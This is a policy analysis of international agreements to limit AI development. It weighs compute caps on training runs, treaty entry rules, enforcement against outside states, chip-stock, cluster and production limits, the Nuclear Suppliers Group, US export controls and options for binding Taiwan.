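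An earlier proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), would use trade to put pressure on outsiders. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulation met common standards, and members would ban imports of goods from uncertified countries if the goods' supply chains involved AI. A country would have to impose these bans itself to be certified, so each new member would add to the pressure on countries still outside.

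This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, but it would be harder to enforce. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design it. Experts judged a similar ban under the Montreal Protocol unworkable. A ban on selling access to uncertified models would be more practical, and the European Union already keeps AI systems that break its rules off its market.

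Other drafts would offer members a share in a joint project. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, includes a plain-English draft treaty. The treaty would set up an international effort to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which would match humans across all cognitive domains. Some proposals for a cap include a shared laboratory that could train larger models than anyone else. This could attract countries that could never afford such a model themselves, but the laboratory would be building the kind of model the cap is supposed to prevent. Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for an international laboratory.

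### Where to set the cap

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is one of the first draft treaties of this kind. Scholefield and colleagues compare its threshold with those of several other proposals, including one by Tolga Bilge and one by the campaign group PauseAI. The table adds MIRI's cap and the approximate number of H100s that could reach each threshold in a month.

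| Threshold (FLOP) | Proposal | Rule above the threshold | H100s needed for one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | Ban | 1 |
| 10²³ | Bilge | Only a joint international laboratory may train; nobody may above 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | Developers need a licence | 1,000 |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Ban | 1,000 |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI | Training depends on safety evaluations | 10,000 |

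A low cap restrains more developers, but many more states are able to break it. Anyone with one good chip could exceed a cap of 10²¹ FLOP in a month. Perhaps 40 to 60 states could exceed MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. Only one to three could exceed a cap of 10²⁷, but that cap would allow training runs 25 times as large as the one for the biggest Llama 3.1 model.

MIRI chose a low cap because nobody can reliably predict how much computing power a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin for error and for better algorithms, so they put the cap slightly below the size of some leading models of 2025. A cap that low is reasonable if a single mistake could be fatal. For people who consider that outcome unlikely, the membership problem is a strong argument for starting with a higher cap.

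A high cap would keep the number of relevant states small only for a while, because members would have to lower it as algorithms improved. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The number of states capable of exceeding the cap would then rise from 8–20 to 40–60, even if no country bought another chip.

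MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to slow the fall in computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. One invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut that requirement by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of average progress. However, restricting research creates a new kind of holdout, a country with excellent researchers and few chips. If its scientists published a much better training method, developers everywhere could use it.

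Governments will probably accept a cap most readily while they are far below it, so there is a case for recruiting them before members tighten it. They would want to know who could lower it later. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the threshold for thirty days in an emergency, and keeping the change after that would require only the Executive Council's approval, so India or Brazil would be agreeing to whatever number Washington and Beijing later chose.

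### Which states should have to ratify first?

The choice of entry rule matters less for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP than for a lower cap, which many states could break. The table compares the main options for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, using Epoch AI's estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

| Entry rule | Who could block it alone | Main weakness |
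|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Either of them | Leaves out 18 percent of computing power at first |
| Every state that could exceed the cap | Any of 8 to 20 states | One refusal defeats it, and the list soon goes out of date |
| States with two-thirds of computing power | The United States | Could bind the United States without China |
| States with more than 90 percent | The United States or China | Other countries could block it together |

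Requiring every capable state to join would repeat the mistake of the comprehensive test ban. Suppose a state values the agreement twice as much as what it could get by using its veto. By the formula given earlier for vetoes, it would have to be about 91 percent sure that each of the others would not use its veto in a group of eight, and 96 percent sure in a group of 20. With a cap of 10²⁴ and 50 capable states, it would have to be almost 99 percent sure. New data centres would also make more states capable after the original list was drawn up.

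A rule based on shares worked for the ozone treaty, but AI computing power is too concentrated for it to work as well here. To make China's ratification necessary without naming China, the threshold would have to be above 90 percent. Countries that together hold a little over half of the remaining 18 percent could then block the treaty. The rule would also depend on a disputed estimate of China's share. If that share is really 5 percent, the treaty could reach any threshold up to 95 percent without China.

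Requiring ratification by the United States and China before the agreement takes effect is the best starting point. This gives each a veto, but an agreement lacking either one would hardly be worth having. Naming any other state would give a veto to a country the agreement might have managed without. The two governments could also require ratification by countries that together hold half of the computing power outside the United States and China. This would reassure them that others were joining, and probably no third country could block the agreement alone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's entry rule also combined named and unnamed states.

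An agreement between the United States and China would still need to attract other members fairly quickly. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the rule elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These rough guesses suggest that a bilateral cap could leave enough time to recruit other states, but would fail if none joined.

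Neither the United States nor China is negotiating a cap yet. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. MIRI's suggested path to a treaty begins similarly, with a joint declaration by the two leaders and then secure channels between officials.

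The AI companies have moved further. In July, 1,386 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. It says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists global competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from Trump among the obstacles. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still acknowledged in the July 2026 version of their draft that the political will for it did not exist.

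### Would a cap protect the leaders' advantage?

Countries that are behind could object that the leaders want to stop the race while ahead. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, the owners could keep using these models on monitored chips and would not have to share or delete them. A country that joined later could not lawfully train an equivalent. India made a similar complaint about the test ban in 1996.

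The leaders' advantage would be less permanent than this suggests. They could no longer train larger models, and the MIRI draft also limits further training of old ones to 10²³ FLOP. Other countries could meanwhile catch up to the cap. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their agreement. Developers have also published many strong models for anyone to download, including the largest Llama 3.1, while nuclear powers never shared their test data so freely.

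The objection is strongest when the cap is below the size of existing models. A cap above the largest existing run would let every member try to match the leaders, but it would also permit everything developers have done so far. A low cap would be especially hard for China to accept if American companies kept the best older models. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States should be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal.

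Poorer countries might also see a cap as a limit on their development. Most of them could never afford a large training run and would do better to buy access to a model or download one, but a cap would be a real loss for countries with their own AI programmes. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have outlawed two models developed by public institutions, Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B and the Swiss universities' Apertus, both of which a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed. Both used less computing power than OpenAI's GPT-4, which MIRI names as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

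To soften this, the MIRI draft allows larger runs for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Members could also get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit-sharing and trade among the most promising incentives. Such offers should appeal to states that mainly want to use AI. They are less attractive to a government that wants its own models so that no foreign supplier can cut it off, much as de Gaulle wanted a bomb that did not depend on Washington.

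### Could members force outsiders to comply?

Some proposals would allow force to stop an outsider's training run if persuasion failed. Article XII of the MIRI draft authorises a member to act against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then resort to cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes on data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate against such an attack if it was measured.

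In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on the same threat without a treaty. They describe a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. If so, a state could restrain itself with less fear of a holdout, since it could stop the holdout from finishing its project.

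Striking a data centre to enforce a cap could start a war. Russia, Britain, France and India all have nuclear weapons and could be outside an agreement between the United States and China. If one of them were attacked, it could retaliate against far more than data centres. Kennedy's officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963, before China had a bomb, but did not, partly because Khrushchev refused to help. A cap led by Washington and Beijing would face a similar problem if China would not act against Russia, or the United States against an ally.

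The threat of force is more believable against a weaker country, but members could pressure most such countries by refusing to sell them chips or imposing sanctions. Force would matter mainly if a country already had enough chips and was willing to accept the consequences. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. They also admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea from continuing its nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

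Force is less reliable against AI than against a nuclear programme, which usually takes years. Members would have to discover a training run, agree on what it was for and stop it within weeks or months. If they attacked after the run finished, the outsider might already have copied the model elsewhere. A cyberattack during the run might cause only a short delay, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can restart from the last one.

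A treaty could make such threats less dangerous than they are under informal deterrence. In Hendrycks and colleagues' version, each government judges for itself what counts as an aggressive bid for dominance, and two governments could easily disagree. A published cap gives them a clearer threshold. The MIRI draft also requires an attacker to explain its aims, limit the damage to civilians and stop once the threat has passed.

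However, the draft's safeguards on the use of force are weak. The Executive Council would review an attack only afterwards, and because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The draft also has a doubtful legal basis in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and a state outside the treaty would not have consented to the terms authorising the strike.

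Article XII could also put off countries that have no plans to train large models. They would have to accept in advance that other members might bomb a non-member, and promise not to sanction the attackers if the attack met the draft's conditions. For governments that have long opposed military intervention without Security Council approval, that could be a greater obstacle than the cap.

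## Could many states join a limit on AI chips?

Many states could join a limit on AI chips if they did not first have to agree how many chips each of them may own. A ceiling on national stocks requires that agreement, and holdings are so unequal that the United States would lose more than half of its chips under most ways of dividing them. Governments could instead limit the size of chip clusters, with the same limit for every country. They could also limit how many chips the world's factories make, and only a few states would have to accept that limit.

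| Limit | What a member promises | Whose membership matters most |
|---|---|---|
| National stock ceiling | To hold no more than its allotted number of chips | States with large stocks, or the money to build them |
| Cluster limit | To allow large clusters only at declared sites | States that could host a large cluster |
| Production limit | To make no more than an agreed number of chips a year | States that make chips, or the parts and machines for them |

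### Dividing the chips among five blocs

Suppose governments agreed to hold the world total at about 32 million H100-equivalents and divide it among the United States, China, the European Union, India and everyone else. By the earlier estimates, the United States has 72 percent of the total, China 10 percent and Europe 5 percent. India's share is uncertain, so this example assumes 1 percent, which leaves 12 percent for the rest of the world. The last two columns use United Nations population estimates and International Monetary Fund estimates of GDP at market exchange rates, both for 2025.

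| Bloc (millions of H100-equivalents) | Present holdings | Equal shares | By population | By GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.0 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| China | 3.2 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| European Union | 1.6 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| India | 0.3 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Everyone else | 3.8 | 6.4 | 17.7 | 11.5 |

The United States would have to give up 64 percent of its chips under the GDP rule, 72 percent under equal shares and 94 percent under the population rule. No other bloc would lose any chips under any of the four rules. An American government would therefore refuse every rule except present holdings. Most of the other blocs would refuse present holdings, because it would leave China with a seventh of the American stock and India with 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, though India has 18 percent of the world's people.

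The blocs that stand to gain would also disagree with each other. India would get five times as many chips if they were divided by population rather than GDP, while the European Union would get three times as many if they were divided by GDP rather than population. Equal shares look attractive to both only because the example treats the remaining 160 or so countries as one bloc. If all 193 UN members had equal shares, Luxembourg and India would each get about 166,000 H100-equivalents.

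A higher ceiling would let other countries catch up without making the United States dismantle anything. Under the GDP rule, the United States could keep its 23 million if the world total were 88 million, and China could have 14.6 million. At recent growth rates, the world will reach that total in about a year. This version is probably the easiest to negotiate. But American companies would have to stop adding chips at once while competitors more than quadrupled their stocks, and a ceiling nearly three times the present total would restrain AI only weakly.

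### Freezes and shared ceilings

Governments could avoid choosing a formula by freezing every country's chip stock at its level on a certain date. This would still allocate chips by present holdings, though it looks like a uniform rule. Allowing every country the same percentage growth has a similar effect. If each bloc could add 20 percent a year, the United States could add 4.6 million H100-equivalents in the first year and China 0.6 million, so the American lead would grow from about 20 million to 24 million.

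Choosing a base date would also be difficult. A future date would give every country a reason to buy as many chips as possible before then. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 avoided this problem by using 1986 consumption as its baseline. But AI computing power grows so fast that a base date only a year in the past would require a typical country to scrap 60 to 70 percent of its chips.

A freeze would also be difficult for China because smuggled chips may make up a third of its computing power. China would have to declare them and admit where they came from, or lose the right to keep them.

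A shared ceiling gives several states one limit to divide among themselves. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 15 countries then in the European Union agreed to cut their combined emissions by 8 percent. They divided the cut among themselves so that Luxembourg had to reduce its emissions by 28 percent while Portugal could raise its by 27 percent. The European Union could do the same with chips, which would replace 27 negotiations with one.

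A joint ceiling for the United States and its allies would be harder to agree on. China would want to count every allied data centre, much as the Soviet Union wanted to count British and French missiles. The allies would depend on Washington for their share. India, Brazil and Indonesia might not want to belong to any bloc. Blocs also do not remove the problem of parity, because if three blocs each wanted to match the other two combined, they could not all succeed.

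### One cluster limit for everyone

A cluster limit would let a country own any number of chips, as long as it kept large groups of them at declared sites where inspectors could check how developers used them. MIRI's draft treaty would allow undeclared clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Each new member would accept the same limit, as with a test ban.

A low limit would catch more secret training but burden more states. Sixteen H100s running for a year complete about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, well below most proposed caps on training runs. A thousand would complete about 1.3 × 10²⁵, enough to train a model larger than Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B. But a limit of 16 chips would require many universities and small companies to declare their machines, including in countries that have never trained a large model.

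Negotiators would also have to decide when separate buildings count as one cluster. A recent American export rule counts data centres together if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Negotiators could borrow that definition, though developers might then design networks to fall just outside it.

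A cluster limit would let the United States and China keep all their chips, but they would have to declare their military data centres. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the recognised nuclear powers keep inspectors out of their weapons sites, but a similar exemption here would let armed forces train the models that the limit was meant to expose. States without large clusters would find the rule easier to accept, since they would have little to declare.

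As with a cap on training runs, a state outside the agreement could still build a cluster of any size. Perhaps 8 to 20 states already have a site that could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Members would have to bring those states in or stop selling them chips, and only the countries that make chips can cut off the supply.

### How suppliers can limit buyers

A production limit binds sellers, so it can affect countries that never agreed to it. If Taiwan packaged fewer AI chips, data centres in Brazil or Saudi Arabia would get fewer. The limit would also work quickly because the world's stock of AI chips is so new. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, while the world's total stock in September was equivalent to about 32 million.

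Chip producers might not lose much money under a production limit. If they made half as many chips and the price doubled, their revenue would stay the same. The limit could therefore suit the countries that sell chips better than those that buy them, and the buyers would have good reason to call it a cartel.

A limit on total output also doesn't determine who gets the chips. In a free market, the richest American companies would probably buy most of them. To win support elsewhere, the producers could reserve a share for other countries. If they made 10 million H100-equivalents a year and set aside a quarter, countries other than the United States and China would get 2.5 million a year, on top of the 5.8 million they have now. Reserving a share would reopen the argument over allocation, but governments may find it easier to divide chips that nobody owns yet.

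### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's first nuclear explosion, in May 1974, used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that ran with American heavy water. The following year, seven supplier governments (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada) began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) describes these talks as the start of a body that now has 48 members.

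US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger chose a small, quiet meeting over a large public conference, as the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) recounts. He particularly needed France, which sold nuclear equipment but had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany and Japan were unlikely to take part without France. French officials worried that other countries would see the group as a cartel of nuclear "haves".

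Kissinger promised the French that the group would decide by consensus, would not apply its decisions retroactively and would meet in confidence, according to a summary of *State Department telegram 90533 to US Embassy Paris* (1975). These promises brought France in, but the consensus rule meant the rules could be only as strict as the least willing supplier would accept. The group did not meet between 1978 and 1991. It began requiring buyers without recognised nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection only in 1992, after governments had discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme.

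The group's guidelines are not legally binding. Each member decides on its own exports and tells the others when it refuses a sale, so that a buyer can't simply try the next supplier. Many countries outside the group also follow the guidelines. George Vest, an American official who helped found the group, judged that the first guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons by itself, and Pakistan and North Korea later built bombs.

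Developing countries have long complained that the guidelines restrict their access to nuclear technology. Reitmann answers that two United Nations reviews in 2022 found no evidence that export controls unnecessarily hinder peaceful trade. In the same year, the European Union blocked only 0.04 percent of its exports under controls of every kind. This is a fair defence of the nuclear rules, since most buyers can meet the conditions and still get a reactor. The same defence would not work for a production limit on chips, which would leave buyers with fewer chips even if they met every condition.

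### The exemption for India

Members did not always follow the guidelines when they wanted to supply a friendly country. Russia sent nuclear fuel to India in 2001, although 32 of the group's 34 members had declared that the sale would contradict Russia's commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. In 2004, the year it joined, China justified supplying reactors to Pakistan by citing an older agreement, which other members did not accept as a supply contract.

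The United States then asked the group to exempt India from the rule on full inspections. India would follow the group's export guidelines, continue its moratorium on testing, separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors. It would not have to give up its weapons or join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

When members met in Vienna in September 2008, they disagreed mainly over whether all cooperation should end automatically if India tested again. After two days, Switzerland and New Zealand had accepted a revised text, and only Austria and Ireland were still holding out (Pacific Forum, 2019). The group adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September. This allowed India to buy reactors and fuel from the suppliers, who had organised in response to its earlier test.

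Suppliers of AI chips could come under the same pressure. They might refuse for years to sell to a country that none of them needed, but make an exception for one that a leading member wanted as an ally. India's exemption also encouraged others to ask for equal treatment. Pakistan applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and China has opposed admitting India alone.

### Access in return for membership

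Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI suggested a more generous use of supplier power in *Chips for Peace*, a July 2024 Lawfare essay. The United States and its allies would regulate their own developers of advanced AI, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to stop non-members from undercutting these commitments. The title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology.

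The offer of access gives small countries a reason to join, and it partly answers the charge of discrimination, because a buyer can qualify by accepting the rules. But the offer works only if members control nearly all the chips and other countries trust them to deliver.

The Biden administration tried a narrower version in January 2025 with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls American exports. Eighteen close partners faced no national ceiling on AI chips, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely unable to buy them.

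Each country in between would have had a basic allocation for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 50,000 H100s. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. A government that made security commitments could have received up to twice that allocation, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

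These were effectively national chip ceilings, though some companies could get separate authorisation to exceed them. India had the same basic allocation as Malta. The rule set ceilings for some members of the European Union, including Poland, but not for others. After protests from companies and friendly governments, President Donald Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

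Washington alone had set the numbers and could change them. It has since decided country by country, including on the large sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chip sales to China, which Washington had previously presumed it would refuse. The rule also capped shipments to China at half the volume that went to American customers.

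A government that was offered chips in return for lasting limits on AI would notice how often US export policy has changed. A treaty that guaranteed access would be a better offer than export licences, but the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to refuse sales.

### How well suppliers control chips now

American controls have held back China's chip industry without stopping it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. The Huawei chips' real performance is probably lower, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

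Huawei's output would matter more if Nvidia's suppliers agreed to a production limit that China had not joined. The table holds Huawei's output at its 2026 level.

| Cut in Nvidia's output | Nvidia's remaining output (H100-equivalents) | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 million | 4% |
| 50 percent | 11.5 million | 8% |
| 90 percent | 2.3 million | 38% |

The suppliers could also reduce Huawei's output by cutting off foreign parts more effectively, but their record is mixed. Huawei got around export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations) from TSMC in Taiwan, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Its leading chip of 2025 also contained memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

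Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpiles this year. After that, high-bandwidth memory will be the main constraint. China has much less trouble making the logic dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, will be able to process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, and 20,000 would be enough to make millions of Huawei's dies.

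South Korea could therefore do more than most countries to hold China back, by keeping its memory out of Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made for it in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. But this comparison assumes that Nvidia keeps growing. If the suppliers want to slow down themselves, they will eventually need China to accept a limit too.

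China would then want to know its own quota. A quota based on present output would give it 4 percent of what Nvidia makes, while one equal to Nvidia's would let it expand production 25-fold. There would be few parties, but they would argue over quotas much as states would over national stocks.

### Rented chips abroad

A company can use chips without importing them by renting time in a foreign data centre. Since November 2023, the United States has required a licence to export advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. This rule did not prevent a Malaysian data centre from buying the chips and renting them to a Chinese developer.

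The United States restricted this practice in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

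The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for diversion. American companies building in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on their own chip purchases.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expects these restrictions to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. If they work, the United States will have slowed developers in a country that has accepted no limit on computing power. It is too early to tell whether they work, because existing data centres still have time to apply for licences.

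Supplier control already puts other countries at a disadvantage. Brazil and Indonesia had no say in it, yet their companies now face a licence requirement that American competitors operating in the same countries can avoid. If the two governments were later invited to join a chip agreement, they could reasonably ask whether they would have a vote or only have to meet new conditions.

### How could Taiwan be bound?

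A production limit would be nearly useless without Taiwan. According to a Senate Foreign Relations Committee document, Taiwan's disputed political status prevents it from formally joining nonproliferation treaties, so it has voluntarily promised to follow them. The Nautilus Institute's *A Black Hole in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* adds that this status keeps Taiwan out of export control groups, although it is a major supplier of sensitive technology.

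One way round this could be to inspect Taiwan's chip factories under the kind of arrangement used for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but lost its place in the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the next year. The agency kept inspecting its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, which the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972) reproduces. In 1998 Taiwan accepted stricter inspections through an exchange of letters, according to *IAEA*, from Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission.

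Fisheries provide a closer model for a production quota. When governments adopted a treaty on Pacific tuna and similar fish in 2000, Taiwan instead signed a separate document, WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000), under the name Chinese Taipei. Four years later it told New Zealand, the treaty's depositary, that it agreed to be bound. WCPFC, the commission that manages the fish, now lists 25 countries, including China, and one "fishing entity" as members.

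A chip treaty could create a similar category for territories that make chips. China has accepted such an arrangement for fisheries, and it also belongs to the World Trade Organization alongside Taiwan, which joined as a separate customs territory. Beijing might be less willing to accept a treaty that made Taiwan one of the most important members. It would probably insist on the name Chinese Taipei and on a statement that membership implied nothing about statehood.

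Drafters would have to be careful with any ban on trade with non-members. NTI notes that Taiwan can't join the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it counts as a non-member under that treaty's trade restrictions. If a chip treaty copied those restrictions without an exception, its members might have to stop buying chips from Taiwan, which makes nearly all of them.

Taiwan would also need a reason to agree. Many Taiwanese believe their chip industry gives other countries a stake in defending the island, so they would be suspicious of a limit that moved production elsewhere. The fisheries arrangement would suit Taiwan better than inspections alone, because it would give Taiwan a seat on the body that set its factories' quota.
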